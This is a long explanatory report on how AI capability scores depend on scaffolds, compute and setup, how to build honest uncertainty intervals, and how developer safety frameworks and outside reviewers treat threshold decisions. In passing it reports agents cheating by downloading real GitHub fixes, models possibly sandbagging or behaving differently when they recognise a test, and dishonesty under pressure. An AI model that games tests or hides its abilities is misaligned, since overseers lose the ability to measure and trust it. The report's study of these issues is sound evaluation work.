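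The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It saw the same pattern across its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it hasn't measured this.

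Network access is worth comparing too. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access because agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Cutting off the network can cause other failures. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one, so Liu and Han had to install that program in advance.

The machine can even affect grading. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a test runner sometimes started as many as 128 parallel processes on small test files and crashed before running any tests. Capping the number at four fixed this.

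### One standard scaffold or the best one for each model?

A standard scaffold gives every model the same tools and limits, and if it is simple and public, other people can repeat the test. The SWE-bench maintainers have a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for this purpose, where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. CAIS uses another basic scaffold, Terminus-2, for its SWE-Bench Pro tests.

Rankings from a standard scaffold seem to carry over fairly well to other scaffolds. Bulut estimated the abilities of 25 models from their Terminal-Bench results in scaffolds other than Terminus 2, and found a correlation of 0.95 between these estimates and the models' performance in Terminus 2. That is reassuring for comparisons between models of very different strengths, but close competitors could still rank in a different order.

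The main drawback of a standard scaffold is that it can understate a model's abilities, as it did for GPT-5.4 in CAIS's tests. Epoch AI therefore recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the most that current models can do.

Finding a model's best scaffold takes more work than picking its developer's own product. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 configurations and found that the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models varied by benchmark. Only Kimi did best in the same scaffold on all three benchmarks. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard problems in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode, so Anthropic's own scaffold gave it no clear advantage.

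Trying many scaffolds and reporting the best score also biases the result upward, just as publishing the best of several runs does. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one group of tasks and measuring the score on another, as *Harness-Bench* (2026) does. Commercial scaffolds also change often. Liu and Han cite research that found popular ones releasing more than two versions a day, so the evaluator needs to record the exact version.

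A standard scaffold is better for ranking models, preferably with a second one to check that the order holds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) also recommends several scaffolds for this purpose, because agent leaderboards rank combinations of model and scaffold much more reliably than they rank models alone. A buyer who has already chosen a scaffold should test the models in that one.

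For a danger threshold, the relevant score is the highest that anyone could get from the model. The evaluator should therefore use the best scaffold that a serious effort can find, on a machine with generous resources, since an attacker can rent a larger computer. It doesn't matter here if this setup makes comparisons with other models unfair.

If a framework set its indicator score at 50% on Liu and Han's hard problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would miss it in mini-SWE-agent, with 45.6%, but reach it in both Claude Code and OpenCode. An evaluator who used only mini-SWE-agent would not find out that the model can reach it. The 60.0% in OpenCode is the most relevant of the three scores, although the evaluator should confirm it on new problems. The safety margin still has to allow for scaffolds that nobody has tried.

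## Turn the remaining spread into an interval

An interval is only useful if the scores behind it are sound. One wide enough to include GPT-5.4's 0.3% on SecEval, where every request failed, would mostly reflect the evaluator's mistake. Evaluators should correct or exclude any score they would change after reading the logs. The remaining scores will usually still differ, for reasons that need to be handled differently.

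### Noise, setups and elicitation

Part of the disagreement is random noise from the runs and the choice of questions. This noise can move a score up or down, and more runs or questions reduce it.

Another part of the spread comes from legitimate differences in setup, since competent evaluators can choose different scaffolds, prompts or judge models. Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 15 points depending on the scaffold. Running each scaffold a hundred times would measure that gap more precisely, but an evaluator has to test more setups to learn how much setup matters in general.

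The elicitation gap goes in only one direction. After the evaluator removes successes that came from cheating, a skilled user's best result may be much better than the measured score, but it can't be worse except by luck.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on The Last Ones, a hacking test on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, success rates on software-engineering tasks increased by about 25% when the token budget rose from one million to ten million. An evaluator who stopped at one million could have got similar low scores on every run, and therefore a narrow error bar.

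### What a usual error bar leaves out

A published error bar usually extends 1.96 standard errors either way, and the evaluator calculates the standard error from scores collected under one setup. The bar therefore covers only random noise. It doesn't account for how the score might change with a different scaffold or a more determined user.

Adding questions can make a 95% interval less likely to contain the model's average score. Suppose a model averages 50% over all reasonable wordings of a prompt, and the choice of wording shifts its score with a standard deviation of 2 points. If an evaluator uses one wording and 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points, and the usual 95% interval contains the model's average about 93% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.5 points, and the interval contains the average only about 37% of the time. The extra questions narrow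 the interval but don't reduce the error from choosing one wording.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in simulations and measured the missing variation in real tests. In one test, three judge models decided whether 141 responses were safe. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for about 4%. Intervals meant to contain the right value 95% of the time did so 80% of the time when they left out variation from the choice of judge and prompt wording, and 93% when they included it. For ratings of political ideology, the usual intervals contained the right value only 49% of the time.

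Messing treats some choices as random and others as fixed. Prompt wordings are random, because the evaluator could have written many equivalent ones and wants a conclusion that holds for all of them. Temperature is fixed, because there is no natural population of temperatures to average over, so the evaluator should report how the score changes with it. A scaffold can be either. If a company will only use three particular scaffolds, the evaluator can report their three scores with ordinary error bars. If the three are examples of what people might use, the interval has to be wide enough to allow for scaffolds that weren't tested.

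### These questions, or questions like these

The interval's width also depends on which questions the claim is about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report as NIST AI 800-3.

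The two estimates can be the same number with very different margins. Suppose a model averages 60% on 200 tasks, and run-to-run noise makes up a fifth of the total variance in its marks. These are the 95% margins, in percentage points either way:

| Runs per task | Benchmark accuracy (these 200 tasks) | Generalized accuracy (tasks like these) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 6.1 |

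A common mistake is to treat five runs of 200 tasks as 1,000 separate tasks, which gives a margin of 3.0 points. That is more than twice the correct width for benchmark accuracy and about half the correct width for generalized accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites errors of about this size in both directions from repeated runs of coding tests.

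A capability threshold usually calls for generalized accuracy. The choice of measure also matters for comparisons, because two models can differ significantly on a particular benchmark but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes AI 800-3.

Keller and colleagues also recommend a less familiar tool, the generalized linear mixed model. A simple version looks like this:

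log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% corresponds to 0 and 60% to about 0.41. The evaluator jointly estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the questions. The method is called "mixed" because it treats some quantities as fixed and others, here the question difficulties, as random draws from a bell curve.

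The mixed model can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy because results from other models help show which questions are hard. Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Their accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were usually narrower. The mixed model needs more assumptions about the data, although an evaluator can check some of them.

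The model also helps to show where extra questions or runs would be most useful. AI models averaged roughly 83% on two question sets from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin set, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions than on the fallacy set. The penguin score would therefore gain more precision from extra questions, and the fallacy score from extra runs.

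None of this accounts for the scaffold, because both kinds of accuracy describe a model under one setup unless the evaluator adds others to the analysis.

### Reliability when the scaffold changes

Generalizability theory extends the same reasoning to the rest of the setup. Psychologists developed it for tests in which a person's mark depends partly on the questions and the examiner. It splits the variation in marks into parts, called variance components, and calculates how much of the variation would remain if the conditions changed.

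Hardy and colleagues applied it in October 2026 to 22 agent benchmarks, nine from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and 13 from a collection called the Harbor Index. For a single benchmark, they describe an agent's chance of solving a task as:

log-odds of success = average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

The task, model and scaffold terms are main effects. A hard task lowers every agent's chances, and a good scaffold raises every model's. The terms in brackets are interactions. Each term has a variance, σ², which measures how much the term differs from case to case.

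With nₜ tasks and nₛ scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is:

σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/nₜ + σ²ₘₛ/nₛ + σ²ₑ/(nₜ × nₛ))

The subscripts m, t and s stand for model, task and scaffold, and e stands for the remaining variation. A reliability of 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models, and 0 means it reflects none of them.

Suppose σ²ₘ, σ²ₘₜ and σ²ₘₛ are all 1, and σ²ₑ is 3.3, the value assumed for pass-or-fail results in this kind of model. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. Using 500 tasks raises it only to 0.66, and infinitely many would raise it to 0.67. Using four scaffolds with the original 50 tasks raises it to 0.78. More tasks shrink only the terms divided by nₜ, so they can't remove the uncertainty from having tried only two scaffolds.

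Hardy and colleagues found similar ceilings on the nine HAL benchmarks. The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

In the same data, rankings of fixed systems, meaning one model in one scaffold, were very reliable (0.94 to 0.99). An advantage that comes from the scaffold counts here as a real difference between systems rather than as error. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product to buy even if it doesn't reliably identify the company with the better model.

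The exact figures for models are uncertain because each HAL benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to safety tests with five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and estimated a reliability of 0.25. Its interval was also wide, from 0 to 0.88, so the true reliability could be anywhere from useless to very good.

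### A threshold concerns the score itself

All these reliabilities concern rankings. If a scaffold adds ten points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, so the formula leaves out the scaffold's main effect. But those ten points could take a model over a capability threshold.

For an absolute score, Hardy and colleagues add the missing terms to the error:

(σ²ₜ + σ²ₘₜ)/nₜ + (σ²ₛ + σ²ₘₛ)/nₛ + (σ²ₜₛ + σ²ₑ)/(nₜ × nₛ)

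In the earlier example, suppose tasks differ widely in difficulty (σ²ₜ = 4), and σ²ₛ and σ²ₜₛ are both 1. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64 for the ranking and 0.47 for the absolute score. On the HAL benchmarks, absolute scores were consistently less reliable than rankings, and their reliability was close to zero on several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the HAL data can't support reliable absolute scores.

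Reliability compares the error with the differences between models, so it can be low because the models are similar, even if the scores are reasonably accurate. Adding a few very weak models to the data would raise reliability without making the score of a model near the threshold any more certain. Someone applying a threshold needs the size of the error in percentage points, which an interval provides.

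### An example with three scaffolds

Suppose an evaluator runs one model on the same 200 tasks, once in each of three scaffolds, and it scores 52%, 60% and 68%. The evaluator checks the logs and finds no faults.

The middle score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points, so the usual margin is 1.96 × 3.5, or about 7 points. The evaluator could publish "60%, plus or minus 7", a range from 53% to 67%. The scores in the other two scaffolds both fall outside this range, which is consistent with the margin because it describes how the model would do on similar tasks in the same scaffold.

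Now suppose the evaluator wants the model's average over all scaffolds of this general kind. The calculation has four steps:

1. The average of the three scores is 60%.
2. Their standard deviation is √((8² + 0² + 8²)/2), or 8 points.
3. The standard error of the average is 8/√3, or 4.6 points.
4. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, because three scores give only a rough idea of how much scaffolds vary. It comes from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of scores).

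The margin is 4.30 × 4.6, or about 20 points, so the interval runs from 40% to 80%. Using 1.96 would give a margin of 9 points, but Messing found that intervals calculated that way from about three prompts contained the true value 80% to 90% of the time instead of 95%.

The interval for one new scaffold is wider still. A fourth scaffold will differ from the average, and the average itself is uncertain, so the margin is:

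4.30 × 8 × √(1 + 1/3) = 40 points

The range is from 20% to almost 100%. With three scaffolds, the evaluator can say very little about what a fourth would do.

Testing more scaffolds narrows the interval much more than adding tasks does. If the evaluator tested ten scaffolds and the standard deviation was still 8 points, the margin would be about 6 points for the average and 19 for one new scaffold. If the evaluator kept three scaffolds but used 2,000 tasks, the margin for a single score would fall from 7 points to 2, but the margin for the scaffold average would stay near 20. With only two scaffolds, the multiplier is 12.7, so the interval is rarely narrow enough to be useful.

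These results depend on several assumptions:

- The three scaffolds are like a random draw from the ones that matter. In practice, evaluators choose scaffolds that are popular or easy to install. If all three are variations on one design, they will probably differ less than scaffolds in general, and the interval will be too narrow. It also can't cover scaffolds that work in ways nobody has tried yet.
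- Scores across scaffolds follow a bell curve. Three scores are too few to check this, and the curve can't be exactly right because a score can't exceed 100%. Repeating the calculation in log-odds avoids that problem. The interval for the average hardly changes, at 40% to 78%, but the one for a fourth scaffold becomes 22% to 89%.
- The differences come mainly from the scaffolds. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests on 500 tasks, the median run-to-run standard deviation was 1.5 points, which would be about 2.4 points on 200 tasks. Removing that much noise would reduce the 8 points only to 7.6. If the three scores were 58%, 60% and 62%, noise could explain most of the variation.
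- The claim is about these 200 tasks. All three scaffolds faced the same ones, so an unusually easy set would have raised all three scores without increasing the differences between them. As a rough correction for similar tasks, the evaluator can combine the two margins: √(20² + 7²) is about 21 points, so the scaffolds still dominate.

With only one model, the evaluator also can't tell whether the 68% scaffold is better for every model or just suits this one. That matters for ranking models, but not for this model's absolute score.

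### When the average is the wrong target

The interval from 40% to 80% is for a typical scaffold, but someone trying to misuse the model would try several scaffolds and keep the best.

Adding a weak scaffold can also lower the average without making the model any less dangerous. If the evaluator added a crude fourth scaffold that scored 30%, the average would fall from 60% to 52.5%, but anyone could still use the scaffold that scored 68%.

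To estimate what a skilled user could elicit, the evaluator should start from the best score and calculate a lower bound. At 68%, the standard error on 200 tasks is 3.3 points. If the evaluator had chosen the best-scoring scaffold in advance, it could say with 95% confidence that the model solves at least 62.6% of such tasks. Because it picked the best of three, it should allow for luck by dividing the 5% chance of error by three. This raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.64 to 2.13 and lowers the bound to 61%.

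There is no matching upper bound, since better elicitation could raise the score by an unknown amount. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a model may also deliberately underperform when it is being tested. The safety margin should include an allowance for both, the size of which is a matter of judgement.

Repeated attempts raise the same problem, because a model may fail a task in all ten of an evaluator's attempts and still solve it for someone who can make 500. Ye shows that the data support only a lower bound on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, when k is much larger than the number of attempts the evaluator made.

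A better estimate of the best scaffold's score requires separate tasks for tuning and for the final score. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score as a starting point.

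This makes the final score less precise. Only 40 to 60 of 200 tasks would be left for scoring, and the margin of error on a score of 68% would be 12 to 14 points. According to the guidance, the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share of the total. If 50 are enough for tuning, the other 150 give a margin of about 7.5 points.

### What to publish with the interval

"60%, plus or minus 7" could describe a model in one scaffold or an average over many, and a reader can't recalculate it for a different purpose. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't say how the evaluator elicited the performance is really a claim about a testing configuration. Other people need the following to check an interval or replace it with their own:

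1. The target. State whether the interval is for these tasks or similar ones, and for one scaffold, an average over scaffolds or a lower bound on the best. Give the formula, the confidence level and the choices treated as random.
2. The result of every attempt. The most useful file has one row per attempt, with the task, scaffold, run number and mark. The three-scaffold example would need only 600 rows, which would be enough to recalculate every interval above. Five runs per scaffold would make 3,000 rows and also reveal the run-to-run noise. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting how much results vary between runs on each task. If the tasks are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can replace their text with numbers.
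3. The exact setup. The International Network's list includes the model version, the provider, the version of the evaluation code, the prompts, the inference settings and the scoring rules. It also asks evaluators to say whether the model's safeguards were on.
4. Everything the evaluator tried. That means each configuration, including the discarded ones, and which tasks it used for tuning. Without this, nobody can correct for choosing the best of several.
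5. The logs. These should include the model's full transcripts and those of any judge model, so that others can look for grading mistakes and cheating. For dangerous material, the evaluator can give access to a few trusted reviewers.
6. The limits of the elicitation effort. Give the token budget, the time people spent on improving the setup, and any methods they left out, such as further training. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish their capability results as lower bounds, together with these conditions.

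## What safety frameworks now say about uncertain scores

Once an evaluator has published an interval for a model's score, the developer's safety framework sets the rules for deciding whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The frameworks of four leading companies leave most of that decision to judgement and contain few numbers to compare with a test score.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. xAI's framework (2026) took effect on June 30. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15, 2025, but OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

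| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | xAI (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a number? | Only for AI research: progress at double the usual rate, or models that could replace its researchers at a competitive cost | Indicator scores for automated tests, but the framework doesn't list them | Alert thresholds for tests, but the framework doesn't list them | No |
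| Who measures? | The company, with outside review in some cases | The company, with outside testers in some cases | The company, with outside experts as needed | The company |
| Under what elicitation? | "Significant effort", with no set method | The most that a likely attacker could get from the model | Scaffolding and other aids that users might add | "State-of-the-art" evaluations, with no set method |
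| With what margin? | No set margin | Treats results as a lower bound, with no set margin | Alerts should come before the model reaches the dangerous level | A "margin of security" of no stated size |
| Who decides when evidence conflicts? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies | The company, by "overall judgment" |

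OpenAI gives the most detail on elicitation. Its evaluators are supposed to use the model's highest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available. These requirements rule out many of the weak setups that produce low scores, but they don't settle what to do when two strong setups produce different scores.

Anthropic bases its threshold for automated AI research on the pace of AI progress, not on a benchmark score. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, automation could plausibly explain much of the difference, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. "Twice as fast" means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which multiplies their combined effect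 by 9. At double the rate, the combined effect would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year. The company has to estimate this rate from many kinds of evidence, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy had more numerical rules about measurement, including a sixfold buffer for further scaling and a rule about spending 1% of computing power on elicitation. Anthropic replaced both with general requirements, such as matching the effort it expects from potential attackers, because it thought the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

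Anthropic (2026) reports that the company also failed to follow some of its own rules in the policy's first year. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, the evaluators hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that the risk from these lapses was minimal, but they show that a precise margin is of little use if nobody can measure it.

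### How xAI's numbers came and went

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with a table of benchmarks and cut-offs. Each cut-off was a placeholder, "X%", followed by an example. Four of them were:

| Benchmark | Example cut-off | Reference scores in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory questions) | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best models |
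| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biological knowledge) | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% for the best model, pass@10 |

Under the draft, xAI's safeguards were adequate only if Grok scored within these example cut-offs, so the scores partly measured the safeguards. A model that knew the answers could pass by refusing to give them, even though the cut-offs look strict. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was already 17 points over the one for WMDP-Bio. Scoring a model with its safeguards in place is a sensible way to test a product, but it reveals little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

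The draft also left the setup open, including how many attempts Grok would get at each challenge. Cybench has 40 challenges, so the 30% cut-off is 12 of them. The reference score of 35% means the best model solved 14 at least once in ten attempts. A model that solved ten challenges on a typical single run and 14 over ten runs would be below the cut-off by the first count and above it by the second. Even a clear failure might not have blocked a release, because xAI said a model's benefits could outweigh its risks on a particular benchmark.

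The version that xAI (2025) published in August kept most of the benchmarks but replaced their cut-offs with two criteria for deploying a model. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

Both criteria concern how the model behaves rather than what it can do. The first is also weaker than it sounds if users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. The answer rate alone doesn't show whether the model behaves this way or always answers the same 5% of questions, and xAI didn't publish the questions or say how many there were.

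There are more serious objections to the MASK criterion. It is very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. It was also xAI's only numerical criterion for the risk of losing control of a model, although lying under pressure is a small part of that risk. The February draft had also proposed cut-offs for other traits, such as valuing power and resisting changes to the model's values. xAI itself warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, which would make a good MASK score less reassuring. But MASK is public, so outsiders could run it and check whether xAI had met its own standard, and xAI said it planned to add more thresholds.

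By June 2026, xAI had dropped both numbers. It now decides whether risks are acceptable after "incorporating a margin of security", but doesn't say how large the margin is. It sets no cut-off score on any benchmark. The final decision reflects an "overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the evaluation methods were.

Under the new text, xAI's evaluators should give less weight to a score from a broken test, which is better than a fixed cut-off that treats it like any other score. But an outsider could have checked a dishonesty rate of 60% against the 2025 rule, and can't check it against an overall judgement.

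### Cut-offs for developers behind the frontier

Numerical cut-offs make more sense for a developer whose models are well behind the best ones. If a cheap test shows that a model is clearly weaker than models whose risks are already known, the developer may not need expensive tests for specific dangers. METR's template for this approach, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, leaves the cut-offs blank for the developer to fill in and lists reference scores from 2024 models and human experts beside them. Reaching any cut-off triggers more thorough testing.

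The reference scores come from different setups. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about faulty laboratory protocols, the template gives 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o, both by majority vote (consensus@32). On BioLP-bench, it gives 33% for o1 and 20% for GPT-4o, both for a single attempt (pass@1). The scores for o1-preview and o1 are labelled "post-mitigation", so they come from models with safety measures in place.

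Suppose a developer chose 60% as its ProtocolQA cut-off because that is well below 73.1%. If its model scored 56% on single attempts and 62% by majority vote, the model would pass under the first method and fail under the second. The template allows "consensus@k, etc. where appropriate" without specifying when that is. A developer who fills in the template should therefore write the setup next to each number and test its own model the same way as the reference model.

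METR tells developers to set the cut-offs significantly below expert performance, which leaves room for some of these differences. The template is much stricter about elicitation for models that reach the cut-offs. To rule out a dangerous capability in such a model, the developer has to show that it can't do a relevant task even after the kind of effort a malicious actor with full access might make, including further training and having several agents work together. A footnote mentions a safety margin to be discussed later, but the template never sets one.

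Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, committed in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy to putting a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations in place once its models exceeded 50% on a single benchmark, LiveCodeBench. A cut-off on this benchmark also needs a range of problem dates. METR's template gives one for its own LiveCodeBench reference score, which is 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from April and May 2024. A cut-off like Magic's is useful as an early warning, but it is a very poor measure of danger. DeepSeek's R1 was well past 50% by January 2025.

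### What the EU Code of Practice requires

xAI's "margin of security" has a counterpart in European rules. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, and xAI cites it in its 2026 framework.

The chapter requires more than most company frameworks do on measurement:

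- **Elicitation.** Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating the model, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, they have to match what the relevant attackers could do and the tools that the model will have in use.
- **Validity.** A result should reflect the model and not a fault in the test (internal validity), and it should hold outside the test (external validity). Other people should be able to reproduce it.
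- **Risk tiers.** Developers normally define measurable levels of risk based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.
- **Safety margin.** The margin has to suit the risk. It must allow for improvements after testing, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail.
- **Outside evaluators.** Independent evaluators should also test the model, with some exceptions.

Under these rules, a developer couldn't justify a decision with a low score from a basic scaffold if attackers could easily build a better one. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to choose between two valid scores. What developers publish to show compliance also differs from what the Code lists. xAI's framework refers to "risk tiers" but doesn't set them out, so readers can't see how close a model is to the next tier.

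### Why leave the decision to judgement?

A developer could handle an uncertain score by reporting the whole range of results and asking people to weigh it with the other evidence. The companies now make decisions in roughly this way, but neither Anthropic's policy nor xAI's framework tells evaluators to publish an interval with each score.

The best argument for judgement is that fixed tests become less useful over time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the results to be informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in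 2024, it said that tests set in advance could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

Even when models score well below a test's maximum, the test covers only part of a danger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Expert teams used the model for 16 hours on difficult scientific tasks to check whether it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological weapons. One task involved viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths.

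Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for the weaker Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

Combining these results into one score would probably hide differences between them. The time saved suggests a large benefit, while the feasibility scores suggest that the plans wouldn't work. The evidence also varies in quality, since participants' opinions about what they could have done alone are less reliable than a comparison with a group that had no model. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Mowshowitz agrees with the decision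 on Mythos 5.2, but objects that Anthropic didn't say what result would have changed it.

### A threshold call at 1.97

Mowshowitz complains more broadly that these decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually turn out well. But a developer under commercial pressure can use the room for judgement to pick the most favourable reading of mixed evidence. Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how easily this could happen.

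Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public version put the acceleration shown by leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2", just short of the threshold. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was also slightly below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that the acceleration exceeded 2 overall.

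METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies capabilities by 9, so a factor of 1.97 would multiply them by about 76 (9^1.97), while a factor of 2 would multiply them by 81. No plausible measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

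METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. So Anthropic's reading was defensible, but it publicly reported only which side of the threshold its estimate fell on, and not how close it was.

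The decision changed within three months. On November 9, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 said the company didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR, which had tested the model in September, also thought, with some uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

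Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the pace of research across models. Mowshowitz still thinks the system card was wrong. He puts METR's latest estimate of the acceleration at about 1.9, potentially up to 3, a range that includes the threshold.

The episode is mixed evidence for the objection. Anthropic's public report in August gave the more favourable reading. In November, Anthropic adopted the less favourable one before any current model clearly required it to. A company that always chose the favourable reading wouldn't have done that. But Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". A late decision also matters more when the evidence lags behind events. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic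 acknowledged that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened.

### Can outside review keep judgement honest?

The usual reply is that outsiders can check the developer's reasoning. Outside reviewers have sometimes disagreed with it publicly. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change its public report along the same lines. The 1.97 figure became public only because METR had seen the private report.

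Outside review is limited, though, mainly because the developer controls the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust, as well as Anthropic's.

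An earlier review had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Anthropic's current policy has stronger rules for reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in the company, they get a nearly complete copy of the report, and they can publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the choice of reviewer.

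But a full review is mandatory only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the AI research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, no full review is required. The Trust can still request one, which is an important safeguard because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's conclusion.

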